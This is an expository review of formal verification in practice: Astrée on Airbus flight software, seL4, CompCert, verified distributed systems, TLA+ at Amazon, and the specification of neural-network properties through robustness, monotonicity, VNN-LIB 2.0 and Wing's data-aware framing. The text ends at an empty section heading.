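Astrée is an analyser that researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing in 2001. It checks C programs for run-time errors such as overflow, division by zero and access beyond the end of an array. Blanchet and colleagues chose these errors partly because the rules of C, the machine and the programming guidelines already define them, so nobody has to write a separate specification. They designed Astrée for programs that control aircraft and similar machines. These programs repeatedly read sensors, compute, send commands and wait for the next clock tick.

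The team refined Astrée on a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could treat every alarm as a fault in the analyser. They traced alarms to their causes, then made a calculation more precise or added a new abstract domain. For example, a program might store the answer to "is x zero?" in a variable B and later divide by x only if B is false. Intervals lose the connection between B and x, so the team added a domain that keeps it. They added another for digital filters, which smooth sensor readings, because intervals and octagons gave no useful limits on the filters' output. On the team's main program, which had 132,000 lines, these changes cut false alarms from 1,200 to 11, or to 3 for some versions.

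The analysis also had to be precise without taking too long. The main program had about 10,000 global variables, and the time needed for octagons grows with the cube of the number of variables, so the analyser grouped variables that the program used together. In one analysis it formed 2,600 groups of about four variables each, but only 400 of them improved the result. Later runs could keep just those 400, which cut the analysis of the largest program from 100 minutes to 40.

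École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* reports that Astrée reached zero false alarms on the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 in November 2003. The analysis took 80 minutes on a PC. Reaching zero matters in practice because if a program has 100,000 operations that could fail, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent leaves 1,000 warnings to investigate by hand.

One alarm can also hide another. In *Astrée*, Airbus engineers Delmas and Souyris (2007) describe a program that writes to position i of a four-element array, where i can be as high as 10, and then divides by x. Astrée warns about the array but not about the division, because it assumes that the program stops if the first error happens. On a real machine, the faulty write might set x to zero and the program might carry on. So the lack of a warning about the division is little evidence that it is safe until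 someone has dealt with the array warning.

Delmas and Souyris also show how much work the users did. Their program had about 200,000 lines, each analysis took about six hours, and the first one produced 467 alarms. One frequently used piece of code widened the computed ranges by a factor of about 200 in a single use. No existing setting could fix this, so Airbus sent a small example to Astrée's developers, who added an option that removed 140 alarms. The engineers then worked on the remaining 327. Delmas and Souyris say Astrée gives users enough options to help bring the count down to zero.

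Cousot credits the success of tools like this to six qualities. They solve practical problems, give trustworthy results, don't require users to change how they program, work in odd industrial settings, scale to millions of lines of code, and produce few or no false alarms. The Airbus results support much of this list, with two reservations.

Users still have to describe the environment. Delmas and Souyris gave Astrée a range for every sensor input, told it that sines lie between −1 and 1, and limited the main loop to 3.6 million passes. As Jackson worried, the proof no longer applies if a faulty sensor delivers a value outside its range.

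Astrée's results also come from one family of programs. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) reports that the developers removed all false alarms for Airbus control programs of up to a million lines, but that Astrée cannot analyse most C programs precisely and efficiently, even though it accepts a large class of them. A later version, AstréeA, handles programs whose parts run at the same time. After four years of work, it could analyse 1.6 million lines of such aircraft software, "albeit with many alarms", according to *INS*, a document from ANR, the French research agency that funded the work.

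Cousot says that this kind of precision is possible only for a well-defined family of programs. Astrée's developers succeeded by learning in detail how one class of product works, down to its digital filters. Astrée is therefore better evidence for specialisation than anything in Jackson's piece.

### One thread at a time

Cook writes about concurrency, in which threads, or sequences of instructions, run alongside each other and often share variables. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, so checking every order quickly becomes impossible. Cook instead proves something about one thread by replacing all the others with a short description of what they can do to its variables.

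Popeea and Rybalchenko discuss an example like this one in *Compositional Termination Proofs for Multi-Threaded Programs*. Thread A takes a lock, subtracts 1 from x until x is no longer positive, and releases the lock. Thread B repeatedly takes the same lock, sets x to an arbitrary number, and releases the lock. Only one thread can hold the lock at a time. Without the lock, B could keep raising x just before A finished, and A might run forever.

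The proof begins by ignoring B. An ordinary termination prover shows that x falls on every pass of A's loop and that the loop runs only while x is positive. A decreasing quantity used in this way is called a ranking function. From it, the prover derives the condition that no other thread may raise x while A is in its loop. In symbols, each step of another thread must satisfy x′ ≤ x, where x′ is the value after the step. The prover then checks B's instructions. Only one can raise x, and B cannot reach it while A holds the lock. B therefore cannot raise x during A's loop, which is all the proof needs from B to conclude that A must finish.

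Finding a suitable description is difficult because there are so many possibilities. Cook's heuristic is to use the single-thread proof as a guide to finding one. A similar idea works for memory safety, which includes never following an invalid pointer. The tool guesses which lock protects which data, then uses counterexamples to improve the description of that data.

Cook says the team has done the experiments needed to show that such heuristics work in common cases, but the article gives no results. The technical papers give some. Before extending their method to threads, Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko (2006) ran their prover, Terminator, on 23 Windows device drivers, the programs that let an operating system control hardware. They found eight termination bugs. The drivers were 5,000 to 35,000 lines long, and running times ranged from five seconds to 44 hours. *Proving thread termination*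 (Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2007) also tested the thread method on device drivers and describes one previously unknown bug. These results are good evidence that the tools can find real errors, but weaker evidence that an engineer could rely on getting an answer the same day.

According to Popeea and Rybalchenko, the thread method also could not verify programs that use mutexes, a very common kind of lock, because its descriptions of other threads could refer only to shared variables. If the lock is a single bit, the shared variables show that some thread holds it but not which one. A proof that thread A is safe therefore has to refer to where thread B is in its own code. Popeea and Rybalchenko's method allows this, but they tested it on only five small programs, the longest with 168 lines.

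Even a successful proof may guarantee less than it seems to. Under the 2007 definition, a thread terminates if it never takes infinitely many steps. A thread that waits forever for a lock takes no steps, so it can count as terminating even if the user's program has frozen.

### From specialist art to everyday tool

The article's conclusion applies Jackson's distinction to formal methods themselves. It says that using them was radical engineering for about twenty years, available only to a few experts on expensive, high-risk projects. The field then moved from only writing specifications to using tools that analyse what a program means. Later it moved from proof assistants, which need special training and considerable intuition, to automatic checks inside a programmer's usual software. The article compares this to photography, which let people have a faithful portrait without hiring a painter.

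They think some techniques are more mature than others. Type checking, which rejects mistakes such as adding a number to a date, is already routine, while proving that concurrent programs terminate still takes skill and judgment. Abstract interpretation dates from the 1970s but had only recently produced tools for ordinary developers when they wrote.

This history is right in its general direction, since the tools existed, but the process was less smooth than it suggests. It describes developers using Astrée as part of their daily routine, but the Airbus engineers had to trace alarms through generated code, build reduced examples and ask the tool's makers for a new option. People also kept using proof assistants, including for some of the most ambitious proofs about software.

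The paper's broader claims have much less support. According to the introduction, automated formal methods are bringing "higher dependability levels as a standard trait" of software, yet a few paragraphs later the paper says that software has become less dependable. The only source for either claim is a 2001 conference talk, cited for the decline. The paper also says that developers without much mathematical ability can understand and use formal specifications. This may well be true, but the paper cites no study that tested it. Neither this paper nor Wing's from 1990 compares the cost of formal methods with that of testing.

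The article also says little about a choice that made much of the automation possible, which was to check requirements that make sense for almost any program or critical thread. Astrée checks for run-time errors, and Cook's tools check termination and memory safety. The tool's developers can build such requirements in once, so users have little or nothing to specify. But somebody still has to write down a requirement like "The aircraft responds correctly to the pilot" for each product. The ready-made requirements are less useful for learned systems, because a neural network can run without run-time errors and still fail to recognise a pedestrian.

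## How well have formal methods worked on written programs?

Astrée checks requirements that apply to almost any program. Other projects have proved that a program does everything in a specification written for it alone. The best known are seL4, an operating-system kernel, and CompCert, a compiler. Amazon has mostly checked designs instead of code, which takes less work. Researchers have tested CompCert and several other verified systems to find bugs the proofs missed.

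### A kernel with a proof

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can do any amount of damage. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel cut down to a few basic services. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) describe how they proved seL4 correct with the proof assistant Isabelle. They finished the main proof in July 2009.

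The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification states what each operation must do, an executable design adds data structures and algorithms, and the C code is what actually runs. The team proved that

behaviours of the code ⊆ behaviours of the design ⊆ behaviours the specification allows.

This relation is called refinement. It is the same kind of containment as Cousot's B ⊆ P, but here people wrote the proof and Isabelle checked it. Once refinement is proved, many properties can be proved for the short abstract specification alone, and they then hold for the code too. One example is integrity, which means that programs cannot change data without permission. Proving it took about seven person-months, and the team estimates that a direct proof about the code would have taken roughly ten times as long.

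Proving confidentiality took 41 person-months, because refinement does not automatically preserve it. Suppose the specification lets the kernel run either of two waiting programs next. Code that chooses between them based on a secret bit satisfies the specification, but anyone who can see which program runs first learns the bit. The team had to remove such free choices from the specification before the proof could carry over to the code.

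In *seL4*, an article for *Communications of the ACM*, the team assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. A later proof connected the C code to the machine code, which removed the need to trust the compiler. In 2014 the team still assumed that the hardware, boot code, handwritten assembly code and cache management were correct. The proof covered the versions of seL4 for ARM processors but not the one for Intel's x86.

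The seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years to develop, and its correctness proof took 20.5. About nine of the 20.5 went into general tools and libraries, and the rest went into work specific to seL4. Klein and colleagues put the total cost at $362 per line of code, and estimate $127 per line for a second kernel built the same way. For comparison, they cite an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for software certified to a high security level.

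The developers of seL4 conclude that verified software takes only about twice as much work as ordinary software. They compare two estimates: eight person-years for a second verified kernel, and four for an unverified one according to a standard costing formula. If they had used the 2.2 person-years that seL4 actually took to develop, excluding verification, the ratio would be nearly four.

Verification uncovered 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and work on the x86 version had uncovered before verification began in earnest. For instance, the interrupt controller returns 255 when no interrupt is active, but in one place the code checked for zero. None of the 144 was a deep flaw, because the team had already verified the design. Comparing the two counts slightly overstates the advantage of proof, because the first 16 defects were found through ordinary use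 rather than a systematic search.

Every change to the kernel can break part of the proof, and the cost of repairing it varies enormously:

| Change to seL4 | Making the change | Proving it again |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New system call combining existing ones | 1 day | under a quarter of a person-month |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |

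The number of changed lines is a poor guide to how much proof work a change requires. Adding reply capabilities, which are single-use permissions to answer a message, changed less than 5 percent of the kernel's code. Proving the kernel correct again took about a person-year, or 17 percent of the original proof effort, because the feature broke conditions that many other proofs relied on.

Not every such project succeeds. According to Klein and colleagues, a group at UCLA in the 1970s spent five person-years on a secure version of Unix and finished 20 percent of the code proofs. A later project aimed to verify Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running virtual machines, but eventually narrowed its goal to a small idealised version.

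### A compiler under random testing

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. If it makes a mistake, a proof about the source code may not hold for the program that runs. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) specifies that if the CompCert compiler succeeds in compiling a program, the generated code behaves as the meaning of the source program prescribes. A compiler that rejected every program would also meet this specification, but users would notice that immediately, while they might not notice a wrong translation for years.

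The version of CompCert in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* translates a large subset of C into assembly code for PowerPC processors. Leroy wrote both the compiler and its proof in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, gives the size as 42,000 lines, of which 6,000 are the compiler, 4,000 define the languages involved and 32,000 are the proof. Sandrine Blazy, who worked on CompCert, told ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, that a first challenge was defining a realistic meaning for C.

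In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have exactly one correct meaning. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's program gave a different output from the rest, that compiler probably had a bug. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers.

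The testing also found bugs in CompCert. Six were in the front end, which processes the source code before the verified part does. One test included the comparison −1 ≤ (1 && x). In C, the expression in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true, but CompCert translated it into code that evaluated it as false.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's mathematical model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has a 16-bit field, which cannot hold a number below −32,768. The model left out this limit, so CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, caught the error.

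At least 49 of the GCC bugs and 75 of the LLVM bugs were in the middle end, the part of a compiler that optimises programs. CompCert's proof covers most of its middle end, and Yang and colleagues found no wrong translations there after about six years of processor time. After their reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could find no wrong translations.

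This result is probably the best evidence that proof works, because the same test found middle-end bugs in every other compiler. The evidence is limited, though, because Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, and because CompCert attempts fewer optimisations than GCC and so has fewer places for bugs.

### Bugs around the proof

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These are research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers, and each has a machine-checked proof. The researchers found 16 bugs:

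| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Tools that run the verifier | 3 |

Most of the shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the environment. Verdi's server crashed when a single read from the network returned only part of a client request, because its code treated each read as a complete request. Chapar's algorithm needed a reliable network, but its servers communicated through UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages.

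One bug was in a function that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code. The function ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover memory use.

One of the specification bugs is disputed. IronFleet's code ignores duplicate requests, so a request that arrives twice takes effect only once, but its specification does not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this guarantee. Whether or not this counts as a bug, a payment system could meet such a specification and still process a single payment twice.

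The worst tool bug could make IronFleet's build system accept any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. When the prover crashed, the build tool stopped reading after a message that the verifier had found no errors, so it missed the next message, which reported the crash.

The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols, which are the rules the servers use to coordinate. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. Those 12 were only about 2 percent of the 555 bugs in the sample, while 70 percent were in data storage and management tools. The proofs therefore seem to have prevented a kind of bug that skilled programmers still make but that accounts for few reported bugs.

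### Designs at Amazon

Engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, have mostly checked designs before anyone writes the code. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015) describe their use of TLA+, Leslie Lamport's specification language. An engineer specifies the design in a few hundred lines, including what happens when a disk fails or a message goes missing. A model checker then explores every possible sequence of events for a system of limited size.

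By 2015, engineers at Amazon Web Services had used TLA+ on ten large systems. They give details for six components, and model checking found bugs in five of them. The most striking bug was in DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Tim Rath, who designed the replication system, had already tested it with simulated failures and written informal proofs. The model checker then found that it could lose data after a sequence of at least 35 steps. Another team had found a bug only after months of testing, and had designed and reviewed a fix, but the model checker showed that the fix did not work.

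In the sixth component, model checking missed a liveness bug because the engineers had not checked liveness. The method also does not show that the code implements the verified design. When coworkers asked how they knew that it did, Newcombe and colleagues answered, "we do not know." They also could not predict failures in which every component follows its rules but the whole system slows severely, for example when delays make customers' computers repeat their requests, which causes more delays.

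The 2015 article reported that engineers at every level got useful results from TLA+ within two to three weeks, some of them by studying in their own time. Brooker and Desai later wrote in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that many engineers struggled with it once more teams tried it. The first users were probably unusually keen. Amazon now also uses P, a language in which engineers describe a system as a set of machines that send each other messages. A tool from 2023 compares records of the running system with the P specification, which helps check that the code matches the design, but only for the recorded runs.

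Amazon reserves full proofs for a few critical components, such as Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. The team proved security properties of a version written in Dafny, then tested whether the version customers use behaves the same way. Proofs have also made some systems faster by letting engineers make risky changes with more confidence. One verified improvement to an encryption routine raised its throughput by up to 94 percent on one of Amazon's processors.

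Both accounts come from people who worked on these projects at Amazon, and neither compares the cost of formal methods with the cost of finding the same bugs another way. Still, Amazon has no academic stake in formal methods and has kept paying for them since 2011, which suggests they are worth the money there.

### Two objections of principle

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that a proof alone does not make mathematicians believe a theorem. Mathematicians come to trust it because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, which tends to expose mistakes. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis concluded that program proofs could not earn the same trust, because each is long and dull and concerns only one program, so few people will ever read it.

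The usual reply is that a machine can check every step. Nobody needs to read all the proofs about seL4, because Isabelle checks them, and the project reruns the affected proofs after each change. The evidence supports this reply for the proofs themselves. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Fonseca and colleagues report a bug that came from a false step in a checked proof. Lipton's own blog reported the good results for CompCert in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019).

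But the objection still applies to the specification and anything else the machine does not check. IronFleet's developers knew that their specification did not rule out duplicate requests, but they noted this in a code comment only after outside readers reported the gap. Specifications need the kind of scrutiny that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described, though they are at least much shorter than proofs.

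De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also argued that real programs keep changing, and that verifying a modified program might be no easier than verifying the original. Donaldson thinks they anticipated problems like the person-year of work that seL4's reply capabilities required. That seems fair, but they went too far in predicting that change would make verification unworkable. The seL4 team kept its proofs up to date for years, and small changes often took little work to verify.

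James Fetzer (1988) made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. One can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, and only observation can show whether a particular machine behaves as its mathematical model does. Fetzer concluded that a proof could never completely guarantee how a program will perform.

Fetzer's argument correctly rules out unconditional guarantees, but it does not show that conditional ones are useless. Verification researchers can accept it without giving up much. Hoare had warned in 1969 that a proof might depend on how a machine handles large numbers, and Klein and colleagues list the hardware among their assumptions. An engineer's calculations for a bridge have the same limit, because they cannot show whether the supplier delivered bad steel.

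The record fits a broader version of Fetzer's point. CompCert's model of the PowerPC left out a limit of the real processor, and Verdi's model of the network was wrong. In most of these cases, though, the mistaken assumption was about other software, and people could have found the mistake by reading the documentation or testing the assumption. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for such assumptions, aimed mainly at the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

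### Why most software has no proof

Researchers had once expected unreliable programs to limit how large software could grow, but Hoare observed in his 1996 paper *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* that this had not happened. He credited design reviews, well-chosen tests, the steady removal of errors from products already in use, and defensive programming (writing code that copes when something else goes wrong). Formal methods had played a small direct role, though their ideas had helped people understand good practice.

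If a photo-editing program crashes, its maker can fix the bug in the next version, and proving the program correct would cost more than the crash. Fixing bugs after release works less well when the first failure is a disaster or when an attacker is looking for any remaining bug.

Costs and benefits are also hard to measure. In *Formal Methods*, Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020) believe that formal methods save money when people apply them properly, but admit that concrete figures are very hard to produce and that no satisfactory general studies compare ways of developing software. A manager therefore has to accept a delay without knowing whether it will save money later. They also point out that many success stories depended on one determined academic who built a relationship with a company and adapted the tools to its software. The company may well stop using the method when that person leaves.

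Missing skills and inadequate tools are another obstacle. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) cites expert surveys in which the top barriers included engineers' lack of training and academic tools that nobody maintains professionally. Automatic tools can also be brittle. According to Donaldson, renaming a variable or reordering some statements can make a previously successful proof fail or run out of time. Engineers on a verified system at Amazon reported that this brittleness got worse as the code grew, until it delayed releases.

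For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people who verify programs and analysed 29 of the interviews. Ten raised costs and benefits when they discussed barriers to adoption, and one called verification "ridiculously expensive", even though more than half of the 30 develop verification tools that they use themselves and so would be expected to be enthusiastic. Twenty-two said verification is most useful for critical software. Most of this experience predates AI systems that can write long proofs, and these systems may change the cost considerably.

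Even if proofs took less work, unclear requirements would remain an obstacle. Eleven of the 29 said that verification is practical only when the requirements are well defined, or that it is of limited use when they are not. Huisman and colleagues add that customers often work out what they want while the software is being built, so a specification can be out of date before anyone has proved that the program meets it.

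## What can be specified about a learned system?

For written programs, unclear requirements make verification harder. For learned systems, there is a short argument that they make it impossible:

1. To verify a system is to prove that it satisfies a specification.
2. People train systems on examples for tasks that nobody knows how to specify.
3. So nobody can verify that a trained system does the task people trained it for.

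The first premise follows from the definition of verification. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry support the second in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which discusses a car that brakes automatically when a neural network detects something in a camera image. Fully specifying the network would require a formal definition of every type of road user, which they consider extremely difficult, if not impossible.

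Some learned systems perform tasks that can be specified. Two examples come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Some database networks predict where a record is stored, and the right answer is known exactly. Other networks propose settings for a power grid, and engineers can write down the physical limits those settings must respect. The argument that learned systems lack specifications therefore holds for perception and language, but not for learned systems in general. The difficulty comes from the task rather than the network, since a hand-written pedestrian detector would lack a specification too.

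Even where the argument holds, it rules out only a proof that the system does the whole task correctly. A partial specification is still a specification by Wing's 1990 definition, though more systems satisfy it than would satisfy a complete one. Nobody can define a good lending decision, but a bank could still want proof that its network never refuses people for earning more. The value of such a proof depends on which failures it leaves possible.

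### Properties that people state

Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, surveyed the properties researchers use. Many have the same form as a specification for an ordinary function, with a precondition P and a postcondition Q:

for all x, P(x) ⇒ Q(x, f(x)).

Vorobyov and Ilyushin call local robustness the most widely studied property. A network f is locally robust at an input x₀, whose correct class is c, if

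for all x, ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = c.

The condition on the left means that no number in x differs from the corresponding number in x₀ by more than ε. One set of problems in the 2026 competition uses small colour photographs, each made of 3,072 brightness values, with ε = 1/255. Each value has 256 possible levels and can stay the same or move one level up or down. If no value starts at the top or bottom of its scale, a single proof covers 3³⁰⁷² different images, a number with 1,466 digits.

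The proof does not cover the next photograph. If the camera moves slightly to the left, most pixels may change by far more than one level. A network can also be robust and still be wrong. If the definition requires only f(x) = f(x₀), and not that the class is correct, a network that labels every image "cat" is robust everywhere. Even when the definition includes the correct class, the proof shows only that the network is right in the neighbourhood of x₀. The two networks in this set of problems classify only about 60 and 62 percent of ordinary test images correctly.

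One might ask for robustness around every input:

for all x₁ and x₂, ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ β ⇒ f(x₁) ≈ f(x₂).

If ≈ means "has the same label", this requirement is too strong. One can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a lorry in steps no larger than β, and the label would have to stay the same at every step, so only a network that gives every image the same label could satisfy the requirement. Seshia, Desai and colleagues leave the meaning of ≈ open, so a specification could instead require that the network's scores change slowly as the image changes.

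Monotonicity also compares two inputs. If ⪯ means "ranks no higher than", the property is

for all x₁ and x₂, x₁ ⪯ x₂ ⇒ f(x₁) ⪯ f(x₂).

For example, monotonicity in income requires that if applicant A earns more than applicant B and they are otherwise identical, a network that approves B's loan also approves A's. The property doesn't restrict how the network treats two applicants who differ in anything besides income, and a network that refuses everyone satisfies it.

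An output-range property requires f(x) to lie between L and U whenever x lies between l and u. The specification for the database networks is a list of these interval pairs. The earlier network for absolute value, f(x) = ReLU(0.98x) + ReLU(−1.03x) − 0.01, is a smaller example. It fails "the output is never negative", but its output is within 0.14 of |x| for every x between −5 and 5. When x ≥ 0, the error is 0.02x + 0.01, which is at most 0.11. When x < 0, the output differs from |x| by 0.03|x| − 0.01, which is at most 0.14 in size. The limits on x matter because the error grows outside them, reaching 2.99 at x = −100. Range properties can also omit a system's purpose. The power-grid specifications limit how far the proposed settings may violate physical constraints, but a wasteful plan could still pass.

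Seshia, Desai and colleagues write a collision-avoidance rule for the braking system in temporal logic:

G [car moving ⇒ dist(car, object) > Δ].

G means "at all times", like □ in Wing's buffer example, and Δ is the minimum safe distance. The rule doesn't need a definition of a pedestrian because it applies to any object the car might hit. But a car that never moves satisfies the rule, and a person who runs into the side of a slow car makes the rule false whatever the car does. The rule also concerns the whole car, so a proof needs a model of the brakes, the road and the people on it.

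Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry suggest working backwards from such a rule to constraints on the network. For example, a car travelling at 14 metres per second that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in 14 metres. If Δ is 2 metres, the network can safely miss an object 100 metres away, but it has to detect that object before the car is within 16 metres of it. This calculation shows which mistakes matter, but someone still has to connect distances on the road to pixels in the image. Seshia, Desai and colleagues admit that the constraints they have derived this way guide the search for counterexamples and are not a specification of the network.

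A rule for the network itself is easier to state when its inputs are physical quantities. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with only five inputs. A specifier could forbid such a network from advising the pilot to carry on when another aircraft is close and straight ahead.

Equivalence compares two networks, f and g:

for all x in X, |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε.

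Engineers might want to prove equivalence after quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. If we round the weights in the absolute-value network to one decimal place, we get g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is exactly |x|. The two networks therefore differ by at most 0.14 between −5 and 5. Here the rounding happened to remove a fault, but a proof of equivalence would not show which network was better. If f misses certain pedestrians, a g that always gives the same label misses them too. Still, engineers can state this property without knowing what either network should do, because the old network serves as the specification for the new one.

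### VNN-LIB, a language for these properties

Most verifiers read the property from a file written in a language called VNN-LIB, and the network from a separate file, usually in the ONNX format. The VNN-LIB file lists the conditions a counterexample would have to meet, so the verifier proves the property by showing that no input meets them all.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first version of VNN-LIB was inadequate because it assumed one network with one input and one output, each possibly a long list of numbers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) also criticises this limit. To state monotonicity, which compares two runs, users had to merge two copies of a network into one file. The verifier could not reuse what it computed for one copy when checking the other, and the file it checked was not the file engineers would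 deploy. For one competition problem, about steering an aircraft on a taxiway, the proposers even added a connection that copied the network's inputs to its outputs, because VNN-LIB offered no other way to compare the two.

Version 2.0 lets users declare several networks. The loan example looks like this, without the version line and the permitted ranges of the inputs:

```
(declare-network f
    (declare-input  a      real [1,2])
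    (declare-output scoreA real [1,1]))
(declare-network fcopy
    (equal-to f)
    (declare-input  b      real [1,2])
    (declare-output scoreB real [1,1]))
(assert (>= a[0,0] b[0,0]))
(assert (== a[0,1] b[0,1]))
(assert (<  scoreA[0,0] scoreB[0,0]))
```

The first number for each applicant is income and the second is debt. The last three lines describe an applicant A who earns at least as much as B and has the same debt, but gets a lower score. If no such pair exists, the network is monotone in income. To specify that a network is equivalent to its retrained or quantised version, the user replaces "equal-to" with "isomorphic-to", which means the networks have the same structure but may have different weights. Users can also name several inputs and outputs, such as an image and data about it, and set conditions on values in hidden layers.

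Many verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds its results, so a proof can fail for the network that actually runs. This is the same kind of mismatch as between unlimited and 32-bit integers. Version 1.0 gave users no way to state which numbers they meant. In version 2.0, they can choose a computer format such as float32, or write "real" and accept that the result may be unsound for the running network.

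Version 1.0 also had no formal grammar and did not define exactly what a query means, so it was not a formal specification language in Wing's sense. Developers wrote verifiers that accepted incompatible versions of it. Roy and colleagues define the grammar and the meaning, and write the definitions in the proof assistant Agda to check that they are consistent. The meaning of a query still depends on ONNX, which has no formal definition. Roy and colleagues specify what such a definition must contain. A group formed in 2024 to write one for part of ONNX, but it had not announced a release date when Roy and colleagues published their paper.

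People adopted VNN-LIB 2.0 quickly. In the 2026 competition, all 24 problem sets in the main track had a 2.0 version, and four of the six in the extended track were available only in that version. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tools handled most of the 2.0 files and fell back on version 1.0 for the rest.

### Adding the data to the question

A VNN-LIB query is about whether a bad input exists, not how often one occurs. Wing (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, argued that for learned systems the second question is often the right one. Traditional verification tries to establish

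E, M ⊨ P,

which means that the system M satisfies the property P in the environment E. For a learned model, Wing proposes

D, M ⊨ P,

where D describes the data, both what developers already have and what the model will meet later.

A model doesn't need to work on every conceivable input. The camera images that Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry discuss have 1,000 × 600 pixels in three colours. There are 256^1,800,000 possible images of this kind, a number with more than four million digits, and nearly all of them are meaningless noise. Restricting the property to images that a camera on a road might take would require a formula for those images, which is about as hard to write as a formula for pedestrians. We therefore lack a formal precondition as well as a formal postcondition.

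A probability avoids having to draw this line. One can require that

Pr[Q(x, f(x))] ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from D,

so that the property may fail on a small share δ of the inputs. Wing wants to go further and prove properties for a whole class of distributions, because future data will differ from past data. For example, a recruiting tool that is fair to one group of applicants should ideally be fair to future groups as well.

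Wing asks how anyone can trust the description of D. It may rest on the same assumptions that developers made when they built the model, in which case a false assumption would affect both the model and the proof. Wing suggests checking D with separate statistical methods, or starting with a description simple enough to inspect by hand and refining it. Both seem sensible, but D would remain an environment assumption.

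A weight in an ordinary neural network can be negative, such as −1.03, so it is not a probability, and a trained image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image. The probability comes from the data and, in a language model, from drawing the next token. Wing also describes learned models as inherently probabilistic, partly on the grounds that the labels on a network's connections are probabilities, which is wrong for ordinary networks.

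Some properties are hard to specify because people have to choose between definitions. Wing notes that several reasonable definitions of fairness are incompatible. Suppose 60 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 30 of 100 in another. Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of each group. Equal odds requires it to approve repayers at the same rate a in both groups, and everyone else at the same rate b. The shares approved are then 0.6a + 0.4b and 0.3a + 0.7b, which are equal only if a = b. So the bank can satisfy both definitions only if it approves repayers and non-repayers at the same rate. A verifier could check either definition once people have chosen one.

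Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry list specification as one of five challenges, along with modelling the environment, modelling the learned system, building tools that scale, and designing systems that are correct from the start. Modelling the environment is closely tied to specification. If a model of traffic lets people do anything at any moment, the verifier will always find a crash, but if the model is too narrow, the proof will leave out things that people really do. Engineers also need specifications to divide up the work. They usually verify a large system by proving that each part meets its own specification and then combining the results, which they cannot do if the part that recognises objects has no specification.

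Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry doubt that engineers can prove learned systems safe without restrictive assumptions, so they recommend monitoring the systems while they run. Notes on Wing's 2025 lecture *Trustworthy AI* still describe several problems in verifying AI as unsolved.

### "Is a pedestrian" and "is harmful"

These two properties are hard to specify for different reasons. People agree about most pedestrians, though they may argue about someone on a scooter, but they have no formula that takes pixel values and returns the right answer. Two images of pedestrians may share almost no pixels, while an image of a person and an image of a life-size poster may be nearly identical. Whether someone is standing in the road is still a matter of fact, and people can establish it without the image by using another sensor or going to look. Engineers can also sometimes avoid the question, as with the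 braking rule, which refers to distance from any object.

Whether a language model's reply is harmful may depend on who reads it and why. A reply that gives the dose at which a painkiller becomes dangerous is useful to a nurse but dangerous in the hands of a poisoner. No formula based only on the reply can classify both cases correctly. People also disagree about what counts as harm, and no sensor can settle that disagreement. Wing accepts that some desirable properties, such as being ethical, may be impossible to formalise.

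### A judge in place of a specification

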